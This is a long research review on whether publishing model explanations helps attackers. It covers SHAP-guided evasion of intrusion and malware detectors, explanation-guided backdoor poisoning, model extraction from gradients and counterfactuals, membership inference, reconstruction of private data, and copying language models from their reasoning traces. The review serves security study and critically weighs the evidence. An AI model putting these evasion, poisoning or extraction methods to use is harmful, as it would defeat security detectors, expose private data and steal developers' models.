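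That comparison is weak evidence on whether explanations help attackers. A gradient attack uses almost the same information as a saliency map, so the experiment compares two kinds of feature attribution. The researchers also set each attack's strength by eye to keep the changes barely noticeable, so the two attacks may not have altered the images by the same amount. An attacker with full access can also compute both gradients and SHAP values, whatever the operator publishes.

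An attacker can sometimes compute explanations of a language model through its public interface. Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, asked OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini, two small and now outdated models, to sort texts into four topics. The models returned probabilities with their answers, so the researchers could alter words, measure how the probabilities changed, and compute SHAP scores, which they used to rank words by influence. They then replaced influential words in other texts with synonyms, or deleted letters from them. Changing "state" to "commonwealth" in a story about funding for New York schools moved GPT-4o-mini's answer from world news to business.

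These attacks succeeded on only about 8% of English news stories and under 1% of Polish Wikipedia articles, on which both models were 99% accurate before the attacks. The researchers accepted only edits that kept the text very close to its original meaning, and thought that fooling the models on the Polish articles would take much more noticeable changes. These success rates are for attacks guided by SHAP, so they don't show whether SHAP chose better words than random selection would have.

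### Attacks on network intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. Its features, such as packet counts and connection times, depend on one another, so an attacker who knows which feature to change may not be able to change it without changing others. The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack.

Okada, Jmila and colleagues, in *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, dealt with this by altering real traffic. They explain why a detector misses some malicious traffic, then look for a feasible way to make other malicious traffic resemble it. They prefer to alter features that can change without changing many others. An earlier version needed full access to the detector and evaded it 95.7% of the time with password-guessing traffic and 100% with an attack on websites. The 2025 version uses a form of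 SHAP that needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. They report that it also achieves high evasion rates while keeping the traffic malicious.

In *Minimal but Lethal*, Siqueira, Lui and colleagues adapted the approach to a healthcare system whose detector monitors both network traffic and patients' vital signs. In their scenario, an insider leaks the model and its training data. They measured the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Changing one influential feature cut the score from 99% to 0% for attacks that alter patient data, and from 81% to 12% for spoofing.

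A fall that steep may reflect the dataset as much as the attack. In the test network that produced the data, one machine sent the normal traffic and another the malicious traffic. A detector can do well on such data by learning an incidental difference between the two machines, but a detector that depends on one such difference is easy to fool with or without explanations. Siqueira and colleagues removed the feature that identified the sender, though other features may carry some of the same information.

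El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much less often attacks succeed when altered traffic has to obey basic rules, such as that the average packet length can't exceed the maximum. They ran two standard gradient attacks on a neural network and then corrected any values that broke the rules. The correction cut one attack's success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% and the other's from 74.6% to 58.8%.

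These attacks didn't use LIME or SHAP, but explanation-guided attacks that change features freely face the same problem. The loss could be quite different in practice. Both attacks ignored the rules until the correction, so an attacker who considered only permitted values from the start might lose less. The loss could also be greater, because features can obey all the rules and still match no traffic that anyone could send.

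El-Mahmoud and colleagues also give attackers a reason to distrust explanations of these detectors. LIME and SHAP test altered traffic on the detector, and some of that traffic is impossible. The researchers measured how well LIME's feature scores correlated with the features' actual effect on the verdict. When they restricted LIME's sampling to traffic that obeyed the rules, the correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons. On one dataset, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of the same neural network's features had a slight negative correlation (−0.14), so an attacker who trusted one method would often have chosen different features from an attacker who trusted the other.

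Attackers can also find useful features without a formal explanation. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) describes an attack that finds sensitive features by probing the detector, and reports that the attack evades detection with little interaction. An explanation-guided attack would have to outperform such probing to show that explanations give attackers an added advantage.

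Explanations may at least reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Siqueira and colleagues summarise a 2024 attack called MEAttack, which trains a local model and uses explanations to plan its changes to the input. It succeeded more often than AutoZOOM, a conventional black-box attack, with 2.6 to 4.2 times fewer queries. But the two attacks differ in more than their use of explanations, and here too the attacker produces the explanations.

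### Planting a backdoor with SHAP

A backdoor takes more preparation than evasion, but a single trigger can get many malicious files past a detector. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tested a version in which the attacker slips harmless files carrying the trigger into the training data, so that the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless.

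The trigger is a combination of features and values, such as a particular file size together with a particular number of web addresses in the file. To choose it, the attacker computes SHAP scores for many files and adds them up for each feature. Severi and colleagues tried two strategies:

- The forceful strategy picks the features with the most influence on verdicts in either direction. It gives them values that are rare, or that the detector doesn't strongly associate with either verdict. The training data then contain little evidence against the attacker's false lesson.
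- The stealthy strategy picks a value that is common and points strongly towards "harmless". It then sets aside every file without that value and chooses the next one from the files that remain. The finished trigger is a combination that real harmless files already have, so the poisoned files blend in.

The main target was a LightGBM detector trained on 600,000 files with 2,351 features. When the forceful strategy used an eight-feature trigger and poisoned 1% of the training data, the detector caught less than 3% of the malware files carrying the trigger. Without the poisoning, it would have caught all of these files. Poisoning 0.25% of the data reduced the detection rate to 31%. Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed, so routine testing would probably have missed the backdoor. A neural network was harder to corrupt and needed a larger trigger. When the stealthy strategy used 32 features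 and poisoned 1% of the data, the network caught 5% of the triggered malware.

In those tests the attacker could set any feature at will. On real Windows files, the researchers could reliably edit only 17 features. In the runs they used to test defences, with 1% poisoning, LightGBM still caught 56% to 59% of the triggered malware under the forceful strategy and 83% under the stealthy one. One defence, which looks for unusual files, removed all 6,000 poisoned files made with the forceful strategy but only about 200 of those made with the stealthy one. So with real files, the attacker had to choose between a stronger backdoor and one that was harder to find.

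Severi and colleagues also tested whether the altered files still worked by running them. They tried to put each trigger into 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. All the harmless programs they managed to alter stayed harmless, but only 44 to 47 of the malicious ones still behaved maliciously. This wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who can use the files that work or write new malware to fit the trigger. The attack also worked on PDF files and Android apps. Poisoning 1.5% of the PDF data left the detector catching 21% of malware with the trigger, and poisoning 2% of the Android data left it catching 43%.

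The attacker doesn't need the operator's explanations for any of this. Severi and colleagues found that a trigger chosen with a substitute model also worked. An attacker who could only query the LightGBM detector and edit the 17 features could cut detection to 45%, though this took much more computing. But they didn't try choosing the features without SHAP, for instance at random or with the importance scores that tree-based models can produce themselves. The experiments therefore show that SHAP can find a working trigger, but not whether a simpler method would have found one just as good.

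Vu and colleagues also turned XSub into a backdoor attack by altering 10% of the training images in the same way, but this left the attacker worse off. Altered images fooled the retrained CIFAR-10 classifier about 76% of the time, slightly less often than they had fooled the original. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images also dropped from 82% to 74%, which an operator might notice.

### Which experiments isolate the effect of explanations?

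| Study | Same attack without explanations? | Source of the explanations | Would the changed input work in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amich and Eshete | Yes, but with fewer queries | Attacker | Not tested |
| Arora and colleagues | Yes | Shown beside the model's verdict | Yes |
| Vu and colleagues | No | System | Doubtful at the highest strengths |
| Mollard and colleagues | No, a different attack | Attacker with full access | Tested only on digital images |
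| Gniewkowski and colleagues | Not in the main results | Attacker, from the model's probabilities | Yes, as edited text |
| Okada and colleagues | No | Attacker | Yes, in real traffic |
| Siqueira and colleagues | No, a different attack | Attacker with a leaked model | Not tested |
| Severi and colleagues | No | Attacker | Yes, for nearly half the malware |

The hotel-review study comes closest to the situation of an operator deciding whether to publish explanations. Integrated gradients require access to BERT's internals, so an outsider would need the operator to supply them. They raised the share of verdicts that participants flipped by about 9 percentage points. The student model, which an outsider could train, raised it by 17 points with highlights alone and 26 with the word lists. Someone who had already trained a student might therefore gain little from the official highlights, though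 Arora and colleagues didn't test the two together. Their participants were online workers with three minutes per review, and a professional with more time and automated tools might flip more verdicts with either kind of explanation.

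## Do explanations help attackers copy a model or expose private data?

Explanations can make a model much easier to copy, and some reveal private data, but the results vary widely between settings. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of model extraction, nine of membership inference and four of reconstructing private records, with one study counted in two groups. They found no type of explanation that is unsafe in every setting. The danger depends on what the explanation reveals and what the attacker wants and already knows.

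### Copying a model from its gradients

For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient explanation reveals them all. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit adds up the inputs using its own weights and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, so a unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same.

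The attacker draws a random straight line through the space of possible inputs and compares gradients along it. If two points have different gradients, some unit must turn on or off between them, and the attacker can find where by repeatedly halving the interval. The change in the gradient at that point reveals the unit's weights, except for their sign. For example, if the gradient is (1, 2) just before the switch and (4, 1) just after, the unit contributes either (3, −1) or (−3, 1). Once the attacker has found every unit, a few ordinary outputs are enough to work out the signs.

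Copying a network with h hidden units takes a number of gradient queries that grows in proportion to h log h, however many inputs the network has. If the attacker sees only ordinary scores, the number grows at least as fast as d × h, where d is the number of inputs. Most of the saving comes from the fact that a gradient contains d numbers and a score is only one. An attacker without explanations can run the same algorithm by changing the inputs one at a time and estimating each gradient from the changes in the score. So explanations save many queries here, but they don't reveal anything the attacker couldn't learn from exact scores.

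The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, so for those Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. When they copied a convolutional network, a standard design for images, that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, copying the same design took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 ordinary ones.

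The advantage shrank for bigger networks. With VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. When the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients hardly helped. This fits Günther and colleagues' theory that a gradient is informative mainly to someone who knows the model is simple. Today's large models are far bigger than either network, so the hundredfold savings may not carry over to them.

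Gradients help more when the attacker has no suitable images. When Milli and colleagues queried the digit reader with random noise, their copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 ordinary queries.

An attacker without images can also train a second network to generate images on which the copy and the original disagree. Training it requires information about how the original's output changes as an image changes. Attackers normally estimate this from an enormous number of queries, but an attack called MEGEX calculates it from gradient explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, MEGEX produced a copy with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while the attack without explanations needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 92%. The researchers closely matched the networks and training in the two attacks, so the eightfold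 reduction in queries is fairly good evidence of what the explanations added. But 2.5 million queries would still be expensive and hard to hide from an attentive operator.

Real systems often clean up gradients before showing them to people, because raw ones look noisy. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an image. Milli and colleagues found that this made practically no difference to the attacker. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in *MEGEX*, found that their attack is more sensitive to inexact gradients, and needs more exact ones when the images are harder to classify. So cleaning up gradients sometimes protects the model, but an operator can't rely on this.

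### Counterfactuals show where the boundary is

An attacker can learn from an ordinary verdict which side of the decision boundary an input is on, but not where the boundary is. A counterfactual explanation gives a point just across that boundary. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least €37,000. An applicant who earns €30,000 can learn this threshold from one counterfactual. An attacker with only verdicts would need about 10 queries to find it to the nearest €100 between zero and €100,000.

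An exact counterfactual can reveal even more when a model uses several features. If the detector's three features can take any value, the closest counterfactual changes each one in proportion to its weight and lies on the boundary. An attacker who knows the model is linear can therefore predict every verdict from that one explanation.

Most services would use more complicated models and offer approximate counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested how useful these are for copying neural networks. Their attacker sends in records, receives a verdict and a counterfactual for each, and trains a copy on both the records and the counterfactuals. The main test used Adult, a set of 1994 US census records, and the model predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Agreement is the share of new records on which the copy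 and the original give the same verdict.

| What the attacker has | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, on records from the same population | 8,059 | 81% |
| Counterfactuals, on made-up records with random values | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| Counterfactuals, on made-up records with realistic values for each feature | 1,000 | about 93% |
| Counterfactuals, on records from the same population | 1,000 | 94–95% |

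Knowing the original network's design made little difference. The attacker in the third row needs only the overall distribution of each feature, such as how common each age is, and no real records.

However, the verdicts-only attack in the first row is suspiciously weak. Its copy predicted people's real incomes correctly 76% of the time, about the same as answering "$50,000 or less" for everyone. The same seems to have happened with credit card records, where the copy's 78% accuracy matches the share of customers who didn't default. Both copies had probably learned little more than to give the more common answer. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because each query adds one example of each verdict, but an attacker could also avoid it by giving the rarer verdict more weight in training.

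The third dataset, on reoffending, gives a more believable comparison. The better of two copies built from verdicts alone agreed with the original model 85% of the time after 1,192 queries. Copies built with counterfactuals agreed with it 92% to 94% of the time after 1,000 queries. So counterfactuals seem to help, but by less than the census results suggest.

Some later attacks recover a model exactly. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is income above €37,000?", which divides the possible inputs into boxes with one verdict each. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, find these boxes as follows:

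1. Treat all possible inputs as one big box and query the point at its centre.
2. Ask for the closest counterfactual inside the box.
3. See which feature changed and to what value. The tree must split there, so cut the box in two at that value and repeat the process on each part.
4. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same verdict, and that box is finished.

In their example, two features range from 0 to 1, and the closest counterfactual to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4). The tree must therefore split the second feature at 0.4.

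When no boxes are left, the attacker knows that the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't be certain of this when features vary continuously, because a thin slice with a different verdict could always lie between the points tried. The method also works on random forests, since a combination of trees still divides the inputs into boxes. On single trees, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the previous exact attack, which relied on the service to reveal which branch of the tree each input reached.

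The number of boxes can still become very large. A tree with a chessboard pattern of 10 splits on each of five features has 11⁵ (about 161,000) boxes, and the attacker has to query every one. The attack also assumes an unusually helpful service that always finds the closest counterfactual, searches only the region the attacker specifies, and reports when that region contains none.

Khouna and colleagues also repeated Aïvodji and colleagues' attack and got better copies of the model from approximate counterfactuals than from the closest possible ones, even though closer counterfactuals are usually considered better. They think this is because the approximate ones were more varied and didn't all lie right next to the boundary.

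### Copying with feature scores

LIME and SHAP scores don't usually reveal a model's parameters directly, but attackers can use them to choose which queries to send next. Oksuz and colleagues describe their own earlier attack, AUTOLYCUS, which changes the features with the highest scores to explore the decision boundary. It closely copied a simple breast cancer classifier with 100 queries. It didn't work on images, where a single pixel's score carries too little information.

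Another approach is to train the copy to reproduce the original's explanations as well as its predictions. In 2022, Yan and colleagues compared copies trained this way with copies trained on predictions alone, using the same basic design, which makes the experiment one of the better measurements of what explanations add. Explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 1.53 on pictures of clothing, but by 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. The easier tasks probably left little room for improvement. In a later attack by the same group, part of the advantage remained when the attacker computed the explanations without the operator's help.

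### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference is possible because models often behave differently on the records they were trained on. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that gradient explanations can reveal this difference. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model tends to be confident about them. Small changes to these records barely affect its output, so the values in their gradients are close to zero. New records are more often near the boundary, where the output is sensitive to some features, so the values in their gradients are more spread out.

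The attacker measures this spread with

variance = sum over features of (feature's score − average score)²

and guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance is below some threshold. For example, an explanation with scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 has a variance of 0.02, while one with scores of 2, −1 and −1 has a variance of 6. The attacker would guess that the first record was in the training data and the second wasn't.

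This is largely an indirect way of measuring the model's confidence. If a model uses the standard logistic function to convert a weighted sum into a probability p, its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure and 0.24 when it is 60% sure. An attacker who already sees the probabilities would learn nothing more from this model's gradients about whether a record was in the training data, and perhaps not much more with other models. The explanation helps an attacker most when the service otherwise returns only the predicted label.

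How well the variance can be used to tell training records from new ones also depends on the data. In Shokri and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, it didn't help when there were few features, because both kinds of record were equally likely to be near the boundary. It became useful as the researchers added features, then less useful once there were so many that the model failed to learn.

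Some systems explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most, which reveals training data directly. A training record often appears in its own explanation. With enough queries, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct nearly all of the training data in datasets with many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence on the model, so people from minority groups were at particular risk.

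Counterfactuals might also reveal whether a record was in the training data. If training pushes the decision boundary away from a record, that record's closest counterfactual should be farther away. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) used this idea to build an attack. Recourse is advice on how to get a different decision. The paper reports that the attack beat attacks based on the model's errors when the data had enough features.

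But the results were uneven, as Oksuz and colleagues point out. On one set of credit data, the attack identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Given 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, it would correctly flag about 51 and wrongly flag 10, while guessing would flag 10 of each. In several tests on income and diabetes data, the attack did little better than guessing. Counterfactuals may therefore expose the people in the training data or reveal almost nothing about them, depending on the model, the data and how the counterfactuals are generated.

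A 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues looks much stronger, but only partly because it uses explanations. It uses an explanation to rank the regions of an image by importance, alters the most and least important ones, and measures how quickly the model loses confidence. On CIFAR-100, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Altering image regions without using explanations to choose them also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so some of the improvement came from the new procedure, which makes many queries per image. The seven explanation methods they tried all worked about equally well, so the details of the explanation may not matter much.

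### Membership inference with one query per record

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, need only one query for each record they want to check. They use the explanation to estimate how far the record is from the decision boundary. With a counterfactual, the estimate is the distance between the record and the counterfactual. With LIME, it is the distance to the boundary of the simple formula that LIME fits:

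distance = |formula's output for the record − 0.5| ÷ length of the weight vector

The attacker first has to calibrate the attack on records already known to be in or out of the training data, perhaps because some of that data leaked or the attacker contributed to it. The attacker uses these records to set the threshold and to learn whether training records tend to be nearer to the boundary or farther away.

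The table shows how often each attack was right about a record. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. NICE, Wachter and Growing Spheres are ways of generating counterfactuals.

| Attack | Queries per record | Purchases | Locations | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: check whether the verdict is correct | 1 | 69% | 66% | 65% |
| LIME | 1 | 85% | 71% | 64% |
| NICE | 1 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
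| Wachter | 1 | 92% | 80% | 76% |
| Growing Spheres | 1 | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| No explanation: verdicts on many altered copies | 10,000 | 87% | 89% | 80% |

The attack in the first row guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. Attacks using the best counterfactuals were 14 to 26 percentage points more accurate than this very simple attack. Using LIME added 16 points on the purchase data but slightly reduced accuracy on the hospital data. The attack in the last row gets comparable results without explanations, so explanations mainly help the attacker by replacing thousands of suspicious-looking queries with one ordinary request.

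The models in this experiment were unusually easy targets because they had memorised a great deal of their training data. The simple attack's accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones, so a result of 65% to 69% means the models were 30 to 38 percentage points more accurate on their training records. On the Adult income data, where the model generalised well, the counterfactual attacks were right only 49% to 51% of the time. The headline figure of 95% therefore probably overstates the risk this attack poses to a well-trained model.

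The calibration may also need more than the roughly 30 records that Hamdache and colleagues say are enough. For the results in the table, they set aside 270 to 300 training records and as many non-training records. In a separate test with counterfactuals, however, 30 records of each kind worked nearly as well.

The LIME results partly contradict Shokri and colleagues, who found that explanations made by altering the input, as LIME's are, resisted their attack, which measured only the variance of the scores. Hamdache and colleagues used the same kind of explanation to estimate a distance and got a clear signal on two of the three datasets, so an explanation that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another that uses it differently.

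Even a failed explanation can give an attacker reason to suspect that a record was in the training data. Growing Spheres searches outwards from a record for a counterfactual, but sometimes finds none. On the hospital data, it found one for 96% of new records but only 78% of training records, presumably because training records were farther from the decision boundary.

An explanation system can also leak its own training data. In tests on photographs, Hamdache and colleagues used DiVE, which produces counterfactual images with a neural network, and their attack was right 84% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the training images were closer to their counterfactuals than new images were, the opposite of what the boundary theory predicts. They had trained DiVE's network on most of the same images as the classifier. The network may have been better at reproducing images it was trained on, in which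 case the attack detected DiVE's memorization of them rather than the classifier's.

### Reconstructing a person's data from their explanation

An explanation can expose private information about the person it was written for, even if the model wasn't trained on their data. Luo and colleagues showed in 2022 how an attacker who obtains someone's SHAP report can reconstruct the private information that person submitted.

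For a linear model, the calculation is simple. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum in which each €1,000 of income adds 0.02, and the average applicant earns €40,000. The usual version of SHAP would give income a score of

0.02 × (income in thousands − 40)

The attacker doesn't know these numbers, but can submit two applications that differ only in income. An income of €50,000 gets a SHAP score of 0.2, and €60,000 gets 0.4. The attacker can work out that each €1,000 adds 0.02 and that the score is zero at €40,000. If a stranger's report then shows −0.2 for income, that person must earn €30,000.

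Toma and Kikuchi proved in 2024 that this kind of reconstruction is exact for linear regression when the SHAP scores are exact. For more complicated models, Luo and colleagues send many queries of their own and learn an approximate relationship between the inputs and the scores. Oksuz and colleagues report that Luo's group demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable. The attack recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones, which makes sense because a feature that barely affects the output gets a score near zero whatever its value.

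Explanations can leak images in a similar way. A saliency map keeps some of the original image's layout, and Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that it helped them reconstruct images more accurately than from the model's prediction alone. Training a network to produce substitute maps also improved their reconstructions from models that offered no explanations.

Explanations can reveal a sensitive fact about a person even when the model never received it. In 2022, Duddu and Boutet tried to infer people's race or sex from feature scores, using four datasets and four types of model. They guessed better from the scores than from the models' predictions. The scores still revealed some information about race or sex when the model had received neither, because other features were correlated with them.

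## Does showing a language model's reasoning help attackers?

A visible reasoning trace mainly helps people who want to copy a language model. Feature scores and counterfactuals can also help an attacker copy a model, but a trace is a worked solution, so another model can be trained on it directly. Hiding traces makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. It is less clear that traces help anyone find a model's weaknesses, because a trace can leave out factors that determined the answer.

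### Why a trace is worth more than an answer

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is a form of model extraction.

Suppose someone asks the teacher for the original price of a jacket that costs €80 after a 20% discount. The answer is €100. A student that trains only on the answer could learn a wrong rule that happens to fit, such as adding €20. The trace might contain three steps: €80 is 80% of the original price, 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, and 20% of 100 is 20, which matches the discount. A student that trains on those steps is more likely to learn a method that works for other prices and to check its results.

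### What developers show users

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were all hiding or summarising their models' traces as of July 2026. According to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI treats the hidden trace as something to monitor rather than show to users, Google's Gemini gives summaries of its reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude offers what the paper calls "controlled transparency".

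Developers that hide a model's reasoning do so mainly to protect their intellectual property and to limit leaks, since a reasoning trace can contain private data or hidden instructions that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic also argues that copies made by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. Visible reasoning about whether to refuse a request could also help people get round refusals.

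Summaries can give honest users a less accurate picture of a model's reasoning than the full trace would. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, cite research showing that summarising a trace can introduce false statements and obscure important steps.

### Accusations of large-scale copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reasoning was only one of the targets. DeepSeek's campaign of over 150,000 exchanges included requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Moonshot, with over 3.4 million exchanges, later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, and Anthropic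 describes its targets as coding and using software tools.

Google reported a similar campaign against Gemini that month. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the campaign used more than 100,000 prompts meant to make the model reveal its reasoning.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that distillation is at the core of these companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They list extracting reasoning among the more advanced tactics. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* gives the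 same reason for this tactic as the jacket example, that traces teach a student model how to solve problems, not just facts.

Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not for the original R1.

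China's Foreign Ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. It attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength. The Commerce Ministry also called the claims groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, the ministry also accused the US of a double standard and threatened to retaliate for any US action against Chinese companies.

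In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some outside researchers were also sceptical of US claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from an American one, because they saw a lack of evidence. The advisory later repeated the claim and named Claude Fable 5 as a source.

Chinese developers almost certainly train on American models' outputs to some extent. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing so, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It is much less certain how much the developers gained from reasoning traces in particular. Anthropic's figures count exchanges, so they measure the companies' effort but not how much their models improved.

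### Copying a model without its traces

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured the improvement directly and tested whether an attacker needs the real traces to copy a model. Their attacker collects the teacher model's answers, plus summaries of its reasoning if available. A helper model, trained on another model's public traces, then writes a synthetic trace leading to each answer. The student model trains on the synthetic traces and the answers.

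In one test, the teacher was R1. Its real traces are public, so the researchers could also train students on those for comparison. The students were two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The attacker asked the teacher 10,000 questions. The helper had learned from the traces of a much weaker model. The table gives the students' scores on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

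| What the student trained on | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| The weaker model's traces and answers | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| R1's answers and synthetic traces made without summaries | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| R1's answers and synthetic traces made with summaries | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's answers and real traces | 43.7% | 23.8% |

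As with attacks on malware detectors, comparing against a weak baseline makes showing a model's reasoning look more dangerous than it is. Training Qwen on R1's real traces works 22 percentage points better than training it on answers alone, but only 7.4 points better than training it on synthetic traces made with summaries. For Llama, the synthetic traces work just as well as the real ones.

Most of the benefit of synthetic traces came from the summaries. Without them, Qwen scored only 1.4 points higher than it had with no extra training, and Llama scored slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues call the attack without summaries effective because it usually beats training on answers alone, but that is a weak comparison because training on R1's answers made Qwen worse. A developer that hides its traces but publishes detailed summaries may still give copiers much of what they need.

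This test probably made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The weaker model was a distilled version of R1, so the helper learned to write traces in R1's style. The researchers also had to produce R1's summaries themselves, and a developer might publish less informative ones.

The attack worked less well on GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI that hides its traces, though collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost only $173. When the helper had learned from the weaker model, synthetic traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 3.3 points compared with no extra training, and Llama's by 0.2. When the helper had learned from R1, Qwen scored 43.7%, but it scored the same after training on R1's public traces, without copying GPT-5.4 mini. Llama scored lower with the synthetic traces (19.9%) than with R1's (23.8%).

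R1 is roughly as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and Zhang and colleagues expect their attack to be more useful against a teacher much stronger than any model with public traces. That seems plausible, but the small gains with the weaker model suggest that a poor helper model also limits the attack. How useful a trace is to someone copying the model therefore depends on what other developers publish, and hiding it protects very little if a comparable open model exists.

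Real traces don't always make good training material either. On a set of coding problems, Llama's score fell from 13.1% to 9.8% after training on R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the traces were too mathematical in style to help with code.

Hiding a trace also doesn't guarantee that it stays hidden. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

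### Traces that people can read but models can't learn from

Some researchers have tried to alter reasoning traces so that people can still follow them but student models learn little from them. An early method, antidistillation sampling, makes the teacher model favour words during generation that should make the text less useful for training.

When Hartman and colleagues tested the method, about 59% of the average trace had no meaningful content, and many traces were repetitive. Even the mildest setting cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 88.9% to 38.6%. Because the damage is easy to see, a copier could filter out many of the damaged traces, or ask the same question several times and keep the best response.

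Hartman and colleagues' own method edits the reasoning after the teacher has finished. It finds the sentences that most influence the later reasoning and deletes some of them, starting with those that express uncertainty, make plans or check earlier steps. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change. The more sentences they deleted, the less the students learned.

But the deletions leave gaps in the traces, which a language model rated for coherence, fluency and completeness. On MATH problems, the average rating fell from 4.62 for untouched traces to 4.34 when the researchers deleted up to five sentences, and to 2.56 when they deleted up to 30. Ratings fell more sharply on the easier GSM8K problems, from 4.89 to 3.12 with at most ten deletions.

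The gaps can also be detected statistically. At the heaviest setting on MATH, the edited traces had 2.75 times the perplexity of the originals, meaning that the text was much harder for another language model to predict. Antidistillation sampling barely changed perplexity, but it left so much repetition that a simple filter could catch it. Asking each question four times and keeping the longest response also helped student models learn from antidistillation traces, but it didn't defeat the deletion method.

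The deletion method has another drawback, which matters more for honest readers. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to see sentences such as "Wait, I made a mistake." Without them, the model looks more certain than it was, so the edited trace is less faithful as well as less readable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a copier can ignore an altered trace and build a synthetic one from the answer.

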